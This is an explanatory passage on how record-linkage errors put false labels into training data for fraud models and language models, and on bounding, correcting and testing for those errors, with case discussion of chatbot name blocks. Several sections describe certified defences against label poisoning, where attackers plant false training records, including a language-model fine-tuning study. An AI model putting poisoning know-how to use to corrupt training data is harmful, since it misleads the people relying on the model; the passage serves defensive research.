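| 600 are false matches and 100 are missed matches | 0% to 8.9% |
| 100 of the group's links have been audited, and recall is 70% to 90% | 0.6% to 2.1% |

The model's 6.9% is inside the first two ranges, so a reviewer who knew only the totals could not show that the model was wrong about this group.

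Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces one strand of it to 1953, when the sociologists Duncan and Davis used a numerical example to show that an overall figure may not determine the figures for the groups within it. Horowitz and Manski formalized this reasoning in 1995. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies their result to a trial in which some outcomes are unusable. Suppose a treatment succeeds for 60% of the patients with reliable links and the alternative for 50%, but 10% of the links in each arm are unreliable. In the worst case, every unreliable outcome is a failure in the treatment arm and a success in the other, so the rates are 54% and 55%. In the best case, they are 64% and 45%. The treatment's benefit could therefore be from −1 to +19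 percentage points.

A similar calculation can test single predictions. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, ask whether a model's decision about a person could change if any k of its training labels were wrong. They study linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ.

Each weight z depends on the inputs but not on the labels. To find the worst case, a program changes the k labels that would move the prediction furthest. If the lender's model uses only the surname group, each of the group's 5,000 labels has a weight of 1/5,000. Changing 95 fraud labels would lower the prediction from 6.9% to the refusal threshold of 5%. The audit suggests that about 300 of the group's fraud labels are false, so correcting them would lower the prediction below the threshold and end the refusals.

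Meyer and colleagues found that many real decisions are this fragile. They trained a model on US mortgage data to predict whether a loan was approved. Errors in 0.1% of the labels could change 6.1% of its test decisions, and errors in 1% could change 38.7%. For a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, errors in 1% of the labels could change 49.3%. These figures assume the errors fall on the labels where they have the most effect. The same number of random errors would change far fewer decisions.

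Again, knowing which labels could be wrong helps a lot. None of the test decisions was safe when any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, but over 60% were safe when the only possible errors were high incomes wrongly recorded for White people. Limiting the possible errors this way usually helped people outside the affected group most, so an overall figure can hide how uncertain decisions about the affected group remain.

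This method gives exact answers only for linear models. A developer could apply it to the final layer of a neural network if the earlier layers stayed fixed, but the bound would then miss any effect of wrong labels on those layers. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) studies the related problem of finding a safe range for each predicted quantity, such as income, when up to b training examples may be corrupted.

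Another approach follows all possible versions of the data through training at once. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) represents the possible versions as a geometric shape and calculates a second shape that contains every model they could produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each of a model's adjustable numbers in *Abstract Gradient Training*. The ranges must allow for every possible change at every training step, so they tend to widen as training goes on. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that such ranges can become too wide to be useful within a few steps, and that researchers had tested the method only on small networks.

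### Trying other thresholds and other sets of links

A developer can also change the links and see how the model changes. Harron and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different match thresholds. Researchers can do this without seeing any names if the linking team gives them the match weights. In a study of mothers and babies, Harron and colleagues compared a threshold weight of 20 with a much stricter one of 45.

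The lender's stricter threshold in the earlier example would leave 700 correct links and 100 false ones. Suppose 35 of the correct links and 50 of the false ones are in the common-surname group. The group's labelled fraud rate would fall from 6.9% to 1.7%, and everyone else's from 1.2% to 0.8%. Applicants with common surnames would then seem 2.3 times as risky as others instead of 5.7 times. A change that large suggests that much of the apparent difference came from the linker.

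A small change would be weaker evidence that the links are sound, because an applicant who shares a full name and birth year with a fraudster can score as highly as a true match. The false label may then remain at any threshold. The spread of results is not a bound either. In the Tanzanian HIV study by Rentsch and colleagues, the estimates at all four thresholds were well below the true one.

A more thorough method is to draw several plausible sets of links and train a model on each. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, explain that the correct set of links is missing data, which statisticians already have methods for filling in several times. Hu and Reiter (2025), in *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*, draw several sets of links from a linkage model that assigns each record at most one partner in the other file, then run a regression on each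 set and combine the results.

This could prevent some of the lender's worst errors. The original linker labelled 90 applicants "fraud" because they shared their names and birth years with ten register entries. If each entry can be linked to only one applicant, each draw will label at most ten of them, and which ones will vary between draws. A model trained on one draw might give an applicant a high risk, while models trained on other draws give the same applicant a low one. The lender could see from this variation that its data are not enough to determine the applicant's risk.

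To combine M results, the developer takes their average and calculates the total variance

T = v + (1 + 1/M)·b,

where v is the average variance within each analysis and b is the variance between their results. Suppose five draws give fraud rates of 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.3% for the common-surname group. The average is 1.0%. With 5,000 people, ordinary random variation gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Including the differences between the draws raises it to about 0.25.

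Hu and Reiter also give less influence to links that don't fit the regression. In their simulations, this gave results comparable to those from perfect links when the inputs explained at least 60% of the variation in the outcome. When they explained 30% or less, the method needed some links already known to be correct.

The draws are only as accurate as the match probabilities used to make them. The linker that ignored the rarity of surnames gave a 92% match probability to a pair whose true probability was 55%. A program that drew links using those scores would link the pair in 92% of the draws. Models trained on those draws would largely produce the same outputs because the same inflated probability was used in every draw.

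Cost is the other difficulty. The lender can probably retrain a small fraud model hundreds of times. For a large model that takes weeks to train on thousands of chips, testing five thresholds or five draws would multiply the computing bill by five. The developer would also need repeated runs on the same links to tell how much of the variation came from the linkage, because training involves chance. It is cheaper to train the large model once without the linked data, then repeat only a short final stage that uses them.

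### Guarantees from models that vote

Some methods guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if a limited number of training records were different. Security researchers developed them to protect against attackers who plant false records. The guarantee also covers accidental errors, because it holds even for the worst possible changes to that many records.

In 2021, Levine and Feizi introduced the version that most later work builds on. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called partitions, and trains a model on each. The models then vote on every prediction. Each record is in only one partition, so altering it can change at most one vote. Suppose the lender trains 101 models, of which 80 vote to approve an applicant and 21 vote to refuse. Approval leads by 59 votes, and each changed vote reduces that lead by two, so altering any 29 records would not change the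 decision.

Correcting up to 29 errors would therefore not have changed the decision, but the lender's data contain 700. To cover all 700, the lender would need at least 1,400 models, because even a unanimous vote can survive changes to only half of them. Each model would learn from about 71 applicants, of whom, on average, fewer than one would truly be on the register.

Voting also does not correct an error that every partition contains. Suppose the lender uses 100 partitions, and each model predicts fraud from the surname group alone. Each partition would have about 50 applicants with common surnames, with three or four fraud labels among them, mostly false. About 68 of the 100 models would predict a risk above 5% and vote to refuse. The lender would refuse an honest applicant with a common surname, with a guarantee that altering any 17 records could not change the result.

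The strongest recent results use more information about each model. The standard guarantee assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote, although most models can tolerate several. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many each model can tolerate. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they split the data into ten partitions and guaranteed that the typical correct prediction would not change with up to 219 wrong labels, compared with at most five under the standard assumption. Splitting the data into 1,000 partitions weakened the guarantee to 173 wrong labels. In another experiment, they trained a single model on all the data and could still guarantee some of its correct predictions with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the total.

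These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, but they become more accurate as real networks get wider. The researchers also used image features that a separate model had learned without labels, so wrong labels could affect only the final stage of training. For the lender, 2% would be 2,000 labels, more than the 700 that are wrong. But the result doesn't transfer directly, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, while only 1% of the lender's applicants are on the register.

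### How one merged identity can change many votes

A false link can alter more than one training record. Suppose the lender trains on individual transactions, and one false link adds Jamil Khan's ten transactions to James Khan's entry. If James is on the fraud register, all ten of Jamil's transactions get the label "fraud". A random split could put them in ten different partitions, so a single linkage error could change ten votes.

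*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for cases like this. The number of errors times the largest number of partitions one error can affect must not exceed the number of changed votes the result can survive. A vote that can survive 29 altered records could therefore survive only two such false links.

Putting each person's records in a single partition would help. The false link would then move Jamil's transactions from one partition to another. This alters two partitions, so the vote could survive 14 false links. The lender could instead assign records by a detail that linking can't change, such as the recorded birth year. James and Jamil were both born in 1980, so a false link between them would affect only one partition. But each model would then train on people of only some ages and might predict badly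 for others.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy especially when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues studied models that classify items in a network, such as research papers connected by citations. On one small network, splitting the labels into 80 partitions reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They then had each model generate extra labels from its own partition, which typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. This method works best when connected items usually belong to the same category. In a fraud model, it could spread a false label from one person to others who share an address.

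### What has reached language models

Only voting has a published application to text generation among the methods in this table.

| Method | Training needed | Published use for text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the label equation | No extra training | None found |
| Worst-case label changes | No extra training, but exact only for linear models | None found |
| Several thresholds or sets of links | One run for each | None found |
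| Ranges for every adjustable number | One run, with extra calculations at every step | None found |
| Voting | One model per partition, all used for every answer | Fine-tuning data only |

The label equation, the thresholds and the repeated draws all need a list of links, which ordinary training text does not have. A company could still use these methods if it fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) on a smaller dataset of linked records.

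Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to fine-tuning in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of requests to software tools into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of a small OLMo model on each. For the typical request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the total, to make the system choose a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

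Longer answers are harder to guarantee because each word depends on those before it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers. Ordinary voting guaranteed an average of about six tokens, roughly a short phrase, when one example was altered, and half a token or less when nine were.

Ruling out a particular harmful answer is easier than guaranteeing that no word will change. With nine altered examples, Ghitu and Wicker could still show that, on average, the models would produce no more than the first eight or nine tokens of a chosen harmful answer. The same method might rule out the words "is a convicted arsonist" after the chemistry teacher's name, but Ghitu and Wicker did not test it on people who share a name.

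Voting can also limit errors from pages that a chatbot retrieves. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues that produces a separate answer from each document, then combines the keywords that occur most often. One page about the wrong Daniel Marsh would have little influence, but if most of the pages were about the arsonist, the combined answer would include his conviction.

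Neither approach covers mistakes that a language model learned before fine-tuning. All 500 of Ghitu and Wicker's models started as copies of the same one. If that model already associated the teacher with arson, its copies could all vote for the same false statement. Splitting the original training text among the models would avoid this, but the ten sentences about the teacher would then reach at most ten of the 500 models, and the rest would have no information about him.

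## Correcting the data or the model

A bound can show the lender that its model overestimates fraud among applicants with common surnames, but it doesn't correct the false labels on 300 of those applicants. The lender can correct the links, allow for false links when it fits the model, use a training method designed for wrong labels, or change the finished model. Correcting the links comes first wherever the evidence exists, because every later model benefits from the corrected data. The other remedies are for errors that nobody can locate and for models that cost too much to retrain.

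### Correcting the links

Suppose the lender obtains middle names and old addresses, reviews all 345 links in the common-surname group (only 23% of its total links), and finds all 300 false matches. The group's labelled fraud rate falls from 6.9% to 0.9%. Everyone else's stays at 1.2%, because their 300 false matches remain. Applicants with common surnames now seem about three quarters as risky as others, instead of 5.7 times as risky.

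Relinking can also expose errors in a file already in use. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, linked its respondents to Medicare insurance claims in 2018 and reassessed those links in 2020. Slawski, West and colleagues (2023) report in *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling* that 59 of the 8,665 respondents who had agreed to linkage matched a different claims record, or none, in the reassessment. Their old links were probably false, although a disagreement between two linkages does not prove which one is right.

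To separate the merged identity of James Khan and Jamil Khan, the lender has to remove the link between them, decide which man each record belongs to, and then recalculate everything it derived from the combined entry, such as the number of loans and the fraud label. If the lender can't tell from the evidence who "J. Khan, 1980" is, it should set that record aside.

Joining a split identity restores a person's full history, though in the face dataset MS1MV3 it mainly shortened training. The lender should separate merged identities before it joins split ones. Otherwise it may add a third person's records to an entry that already mixes two people's records.

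### Dropping doubtful links

Dropping every link that is still doubtful after a review can also remove correct links. Suppose the lender removes from training every applicant whose link has a match probability below 90%. A common surname lowers that probability, so in this hypothetical example, most links for applicants with common surnames fall below the threshold, including most of the correct ones.

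| | Common surnames | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Links before | 345 (45 correct) | 1,155 (855 correct) |
| Links dropped | 330 (35 correct) | 355 (85 correct) |
| Links kept | 15 (10 correct) | 800 (770 correct) |
| Share of applicants removed | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Labelled fraud rate afterwards | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Precision rises from 60% to 96%, but the lender has kept 90% of the correct links outside the common-surname group and only 22% of those inside it. A model trained on the remaining data would rate applicants with common surnames as less than half as risky as others, although the true fraud rates are equal. Labelling the removed applicants "not fraud" would produce almost the same estimates.

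*Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) measured this kind of selection in a simulation. The true treatment effect was 3, and a third of the links were false. An analysis that used only the correct links was still off by 0.48 on average, because the people with correct links differed from the rest.

Dropping doubtful links is safer when few people lose their links and the losses are unrelated to anything the model uses. Otherwise, keeping the links and allowing for their errors is usually better.

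### A model of correct and false links

An analyst who receives only the linked file can use a two-component mixture model, which treats each link as either correct or a mismatch. Take the earlier model that predicts a customer's monthly spending, y, from monthly income, x. If λ is the share of false links, the probability of seeing a given amount of spending is

(1 − λ) · g(y | x) + λ · f(y).

Here g describes spending among people with income x, and f describes spending among all customers. The second part does not depend on x because the method assumes that a false link joins a customer's income to an unrelated person's spending.

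Suppose people who earn £3,000 a month spend £600 on average, with a standard deviation of £100. Customers as a whole spend £500 on average, with a standard deviation of £200, and 10% of links are false. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a link between a £3,000 income and a £600 spending record has a 5% chance of being false. For a £900 record, the chance is 40%, because that amount is unusual for the income but less unusual for customers in general.

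The analyst doesn't know the line or the share of false links at the start, so a program estimates them together:

1. Fit a rough line to all the links and guess the share that are false.
2. Calculate the probability that each link is correct, given that line.
3. Fit the line again, counting each link in proportion to its probability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

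Slawski and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known answers, using one set of simulations to predict counts and the other to predict yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the average error in the slope for one input.

| False links | Counts, uncorrected | Counts, corrected | Yes or no, uncorrected | Yes or no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13% | about 0 | −8% | +7% |
| 10% | −23% | about 0 | −15% | +7% |
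| 20% | −40% | about 0 | −29% | +6% |
| 30% | −51% | about 0 | −40% | +9% |

For counts, the correction removed almost all of the attenuation. For yes-or-no outcomes, it was hardly worth making when 5% of the links were false. The corrected slopes also varied more from one simulation to the next than the uncorrected ones did, almost four times as much when 30% of the links were false. A yes-or-no outcome provides little evidence of whether a link is correct. In these simulations, about half of the false links happened to supply the right answer.

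The lender's fraud labels are even harder to correct. Every link produces the same value, "fraud", so no value looks unusual. If the register recorded the amounts stolen, the mixture model would suit a different task, such as predicting how much money a fraudster took.

### Results on real records

With real records, the correct answer is seldom known. Slawski and colleagues came closest to knowing it with the Medicare links. They combined the 59 probable mismatches with 300 other respondents, so that 16% of the links were false, and compared what people said about nursing home stays with their insurance claims. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.657 for the 300 alone and 0.613 for all 359. The correction raised the figure for all 359 to 0.663. But they had given the program the 16% error rate, which most analysts would have to estimate.

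Another of their applications compared strict and loose linkage. They linked nurses' temporary permits in Washington State to their regular licences to see how the waiting time had changed. Exact name matching gave about 61,000 links, and looser matching gave about 78,000. After correction, the two files produced nearly identical trends, which supports keeping the extra links. However, based on impossible and implausibly long waits, the researchers expected 0.4% to 1.0% of the strict links to be false, while the mixture model estimated 4.7%. The method can therefore produce a plausible trend even when its estimate of false links is unreliable.

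Slawski's 2025 work extends the mixture model to estimate treatment effects. In the simulation where the true effect was 3, a standard regression that ignored the false links was off by 0.28 to 1.28, depending on which information came from which file. The corrected regression was off by at most 0.01, with a standard error about 1.6 times that from perfect links. The conditions were favourable because the program was given the right form of model and the distribution of the mismatched values. When Slawski gave it the wrong model of the outcome, the corrected estimates were off by 6% to 14%.

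An audit sample helped in that case. Slawski simulated 10,000 links and supplied the true status of 1,000. An estimator that used the audited links to adjust the faulty model was off by about 1%, but its results varied more than five times as widely.

Slawski also used real data on weight gain after quitting smoking. With correct links, three standard methods estimated the gain at 3.42 to 3.46 kg. Slawski then shuffled about 15% of the links, making mismatches more common among younger people, women, people who were not White and people from common birthplaces. Linkage software can also produce uneven errors, for example when it is built for English names and handles other names badly.

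Using only the correct links gave 3.52 to 3.55 kg, and ignoring the errors gave 3.32 to 3.41 kg. Two of the three correction methods gave 3.45 kg. The third gave 3.36 kg, so it removed little of the error. All these differences are small compared with the standard errors of the original estimates, which were almost half a kilogram. The correction can therefore work on realistic data, but an analyst who ignored the false links here would have reached much the same conclusion.

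All these methods assume that mismatched values are unrelated. As Slawski and colleagues point out, blocking can break this assumption, because a linker that compares only people of the same age and area also makes its false links among those people. If their incomes and spending are similar, a false link looks like a correct one and the program gives it too much weight. In a simulation, the slope was still accurate and the program slightly underestimated the share of false links, but the records in each block were only moderately similar, and stronger similarity would be a harder test.

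*Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (Wang, Ben-David and Slawski, 2020) describes a related method that needs no information about the linkage. It gives every record its own correction term and penalises the terms so that most of them become zero. The records whose terms remain large are the likely mismatches. The method works only if a small share of the links are false, so it would not work for the lender, where 40% are false.

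### Weighting by match probability

An audit sample allows a more direct correction. Tsui, Dasylva and Chu (2017), in *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data*, improve a method in which reviewers check a random sample of links. The analyst uses the sample to estimate the probability that any other link is correct, given the person's inputs and the linked outcome, and then weights the link by that probability. The method allows errors to be more common in some groups than in others, but it assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

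The lender can adapt this idea by splitting each applicant's label according to the probability that the link is correct. An applicant whose link has a 13% chance of being correct counts as 13% "fraud" and 87% "not fraud". This works because an applicant with a false link is almost certainly not on the register, whereas in most studies a false link leaves the person's true outcome unknown.

| Weight given to each link | Common surnames | Everyone else | Ratio |
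|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original labels) | 6.9% | 1.2% | 5.7 |
| 60% for everyone | 4.1% | 0.7% | 5.7 |
| 13% or 74%, from the audit of each group | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0 |

Using the overall precision of 60% for everyone lowers both rates but keeps the false association. The audited weights remove it, and they require the lender only to audit each group separately, not to find individual false links. The remaining gap between 0.9% and the true rate of 1% comes from missed matches.

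The weights do not show which 45 of the group's 345 links are correct, so the lender should not use them to decide whether a particular applicant is a fraudster. The weights also correct only for differences that the audit measured. If false matches are concentrated in one postcode within the group, a model that uses postcodes can still learn a false association there.

### Training methods for noisy labels

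Machine learning has its own methods for training on noisy labels, or labels that contain mistakes. They suit large models better than the statistical methods do because they change only the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Most assume, as confident learning does, that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but the chance of an identity error also depends on the person's name, age and history.

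One method, loss correction, builds the label equation into training. The program uses the equation to convert the model's predicted true risk into an expected share of "fraud" labels, then compares that share with the actual labels. If the lender supplies the right false-match rate for each group, the model learns a risk of 1% for both. If the lender supplies the average rate of 0.6% for everyone, the model learns 7.0% for the common-surname group and 0.7% for everyone else. The correction subtracts nearly the same amount from a high rate and a low one, so the common-surname group seems ten times as risky as everyone else instead of 5.7 times.

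A second method uses a loss that limits the influence of any one label, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the label. If a share q of similar applicants have the label "fraud", the average loss for predicting a risk of p is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q).

When q is below 50%, this is smallest at p = 0, so the lender's model would predict no fraud in either surname group. That would remove the false association along with everything useful. For the 100 applicants who share a full name and birth year with someone on the register, q is 90%, so the model would predict a risk of 100%, although the true share is 10%.

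A third method gives less weight to labels that have a low probability under the model. It has the same weakness as confident learning, because the lender's least probable fraud labels are mostly correct.

Some newer methods let the error rate vary from case to case, which is closer to how identity errors occur. But the labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of an observed rate comes from mistakes. With a recall of 90%, the group's observed rate of 6.9% could mean a true rate of 1% and a false-match rate of 6.06%, or a true rate of 7.0% and a false-match rate of 0.6%. Adding more applicants wouldn't help the lender distinguish between these two cases, because both produce the same observed rate. Distinguishing them requires an assumption or outside evidence, such as audited links. The lender can't check that assumption without an audit, and once it has audited its links, it can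 use the simpler weights above.

### Changing a finished language model

The lender can easily retrain a small fraud model, but a company is unlikely to retrain a large language model from scratch for one person. The company can correct the training text for its next model, but the text about Daniel Marsh the teacher and Daniel Marsh the arsonist contains no false sentence to delete.

The company could add a short description to each mention, such as "Daniel Marsh, the Bristol chemistry teacher", or include more text about the teacher. The formula for knowledge overshadowing gives a rough estimate of how much the extra text would help. In the earlier illustration, each tenfold increase in the arsonist's lead added 0.2 to the relative hallucination rate. Raising the number of sentences about the teacher from 10 to 40 would cut the lead from 20:1 to 5:1 and lower the rate by about 0.12, but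 it would not eliminate the error.

Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce selected information, usually while training it to keep its other abilities. The company doesn't have to retrain the model from scratch, but it does have to choose which information to target. If it chooses the sentence "Daniel Marsh served four years for arson", it removes a true fact about one Daniel Marsh to protect another.

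Editing changes a small part of the model so that it associates a subject with a different fact. An edit that replaces "arsonist" with "chemistry teacher" after the name Daniel Marsh would make the model describe the actual arsonist as a teacher too. The edit has to apply to "Daniel Marsh of Bristol" but not to "Daniel Marsh of Leeds", which is difficult when the model already gives the city too little weight.

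Both methods can damage neighbouring facts, because a model uses the same numbers to store many facts. Removed facts can also return. The model may have learned to avoid one form of answer without losing the association behind it, and a new wording or later training can bring the answer back. Asking the original question again is therefore a weak test. The company should also:

- ask about the teacher in other words, including questions that give his school and subject but not his name;
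- ask about the arsonist, the teacher's colleagues and other people called Marsh, to look for damage;
- repeat both sets of questions after any further training or compression of the model, and in every product that uses it.

Another option is to leave the model alone and check its answer against sources before the user sees it. This can catch errors whatever their cause, and the company can correct a source without retraining the model. But the check has to identify the person as well as the claim. A search for "Daniel Marsh" and "arson" would find a genuine court report about a different Daniel Marsh and appear to confirm the false statement about the teacher. The program should accept the report only if another detail matches, such as the age, city or occupation. Otherwise, it should leave out the claim or ask which man the user means.

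### Blocking a name

The quickest remedy is to stop a chatbot from answering questions about a person. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, says Meta did this to him. His complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) alleges that in August 2024 Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the complaint, he was at home in Tennessee and had never been charged with a crime. His lawyer wrote to Meta on the day Starbuck learned of the answers. Less than three weeks later, Meta's lawyer said the company had improved the chatbot's answers about him and considered the matter closed.

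The complaint alleges that the chatbot repeated the claim to a relative and a colleague in December. By April 2025, it answered written questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." But when he asked who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it named him, and its next answer again connected him to the riot. Meta's voice feature also repeated the claim and added that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

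The answers show only that some part of Meta's system could still produce the claim, although Starbuck's lawyers concluded that it was still in the training data. The model might have learned it, retrieved it from a web page or made it up again. In the complaint, the lawyers do not attribute the claim to confusion with a namesake, so the case is evidence about blocking rather than about how identity errors begin.

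Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, apologised that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem", as quoted in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025). Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias and false answers, as Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. They agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so Starbuck can't bring the same claim again, according to the Mealey's report *Filmmaker, Meta Dismiss Suit Claiming AI Falsely Parroted Jan. 6 Accusations* (2025). No court decided whether his account was right.

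The complaint also says that ChatGPT and Grok searched court records, news reports and lists of riot defendants, found nothing against Starbuck and rejected the claim. This supports checking sources over blocking a name, although both chatbots could also find reports that Meta's answer was wrong. There would be no such reports for a person whose case had attracted no attention.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever a conversation included the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* noted that nobody could tell which David Mayer the block was for. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other blocked names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes the errors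 to a fixed filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The filter can't distinguish between people with the same name.

Suppose a company blocks "Daniel Marsh", and 95 of every 100 questions about that name concern the arsonist. The block prevents up to five false answers about the teacher, but also 95 answers about the arsonist that may be correct. It doesn't stop questions that describe the teacher without naming him, such as one about "the chemistry teacher at that school in Bristol". The teacher also disappears from answers about his own work, and users may wonder what he did to deserve it. Starbuck's complaint says the same about Starbuck.

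A block may also cover only some products. Willison (2024) pointed out that the ChatGPT block did not affect OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models. If the lender used the API to summarise applicants' backgrounds, the block would not protect them.

OpenAI later lifted the block on David Mayer. Entrepreneur reported that ChatGPT then replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. For namesakes, this reply is a better remedy than a block because it protects the teacher without hiding either man. A block is still useful as an emergency measure while a company looks for the cause, if it covers every product and has an end date.

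### Keeping a correction in place

A correction can disappear the next time someone loads the source data. Suppose the lender separates the records of James Khan and Jamil Khan in March. In April it receives the same files, and the linker merges the two men's records again because of the same incomplete record for "J. Khan, 1980". This happens because the lender stored the corrected records but not the decision to keep the two men separate.

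The lender therefore needs a log of separated identities. Each entry should list the records that must stay apart, the evidence, the date and the reviewer. The linker has to check the log whenever it forms a group, because an incomplete record can link to both James and Jamil and put them in the same group, even if the linker never links them directly. The log should also use record numbers that stay the same from one delivery to the next. If the register's owner renumbers its rows every month, "keep row 212 apart from row 9,040" will soon refer to two other people. A reviewer must be able to reverse a separation if new evidence shows it was wrong, and the log should keep the old decision.

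Each person also needs a permanent identifier that the lender never gives to anyone else. If the lender separates a merged identity by letting James keep number 417 and giving Jamil a new one, every department that stored Jamil's debts under 417 will attribute them to James. It is safer to retire 417, give both men new numbers and log what happened to each record in the old entry. Anyone who looks up 417 then finds a notice that the entry combined two people. If an identity was split, so that one person has two numbers, the lender can keep one number and redirect the other to it.

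The correction also has to reach the place where the error began. The lender's own linker joined James to Jamil, so the lender can correct that link itself. But when a thief borrows in Maria's name, the false entry is in the fraud register. If the lender corrects only its own copy, the next delivery from the register will restore the entry, and other lenders will keep receiving it. Staff who used the Home Office's border watch-list had this problem because they had no dedicated way to contact the owner of the source data.

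Everyone who received the wrong data needs to know as well. Researchers who still use the 2018 Medicare links, for example, will keep using the 59 probable mismatches unless someone tells them about the 2020 review. A useful notice identifies the affected version and the records that changed, and the sender should ask each recipient to confirm that they have replaced those records. The lender needs to keep a list of recipients from the start so that it can send these notices. The list should include the lender's own training, test and calibration data, and every model trained on the wrong version.

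The lender can turn each confirmed error into a permanent test. After every new delivery, a program checks that James's and Jamil's records are still separate and that Maria has no fraud label. A company with a chatbot can test it after every update by asking about the Bristol teacher in each product, with and without his name.

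## Deciding whether the system may be released

Someone asked to approve the lender's fraud model will probably look first at its test results. Those results are misleading if the same linker labelled both the training and test applicants. For example, the simplest version of the model uses only the surname group. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks fraudsters above honest applicants, is 0.59 on the linker's labels, so it seems to have found a weak but real sign of fraud. On correct labels its AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance, because the same share of each group, 1%, is on the register.

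In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) deliberately put the same systematic labelling errors into the training data and the validation set, the examples held back to check a model during development. The models still looked good with up to 25% of the labels wrong. One of the two researchers works for a labelling company, which benefits if developers worry about labels, but the lender's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Cook and Klawa also cite Northcutt and colleagues, who found that, on average, more than 3% of the labels in widely used test sets are wrong. Large models often seemed more accurate than small ones on such data because they had learned to reproduce the systematic mistakes. A lender that uses its linker's labels to choose between two models may therefore pick the one that better reproduces the linker's errors.

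Errors in the test data that the model has not learned instead make it look worse than it is. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) found this in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, using materials measurements that software had extracted from published papers, so they recommend cleaning the test set first.

A test set from another organisation is not necessarily independent either. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older language-model tests copied unchanged into newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants. Similarly, if two lenders take their fraud labels from the same register, both will label Maria a fraudster.

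### Building an independent test set

The lender should draw its test cases from all applicants, not from the links, because a sample of links leaves out everyone the linker missed. Investigators then establish the truth about each one from evidence the linker did not use, which can include talking to the applicant. They should ask who committed the fraud, not only who is on the register, or the test will count a correct prediction for Maria as a mistake.

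All of a person's records must be in the same set, either training or test. If one of James Khan's split entries is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model may score well on the second because it memorized the first. The developers who tune the model should not see the test labels.

Fraud is so rare that a random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about ten people on the register. Two samples are more useful. A sample of people whom investigators have confirmed to be honest measures false accusations. Undetected fraud is measured on a sample of confirmed fraudsters, including some the linker missed. This second sample will contain too many frauds that are easy to catch, so it will make the model look somewhat better than it is.

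The lender needs separate results for each group that linkage errors are likely to affect, such as people with common surnames, people who have changed their names and people whose names come from another script. The surname model refuses 5% of all applicants not on the register, which a manager might accept. But the rate is 100% among people with common surnames and zero among everyone else.

Results for the highest scores also need to be reported separately, because the lender acts on those scores. In an experiment by Manoj and colleagues in which the true values were known, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data. An average over the whole dataset would not have shown this.

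### How much a test without failures proves

Suppose the model wrongly accuses a share p of honest applicants. The chance that it makes no false accusation in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a model passes all n tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 tests, the limit is 1%. (For 100 links without an error, the earlier interval went up to almost 4% instead of 3%, because it allowed for error in both directions.)

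A rate of 1% would mean 990 false accusations among 99,000 honest applicants. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the lender would need 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The rule applies to each group separately. If the lender draws 300 honest applicants at random, only about 15 will have common surnames, and 15 clean tests leave a possible failure rate of up to 20%. The lender would need 300 clean tests from that group alone to lower that limit to 1%.

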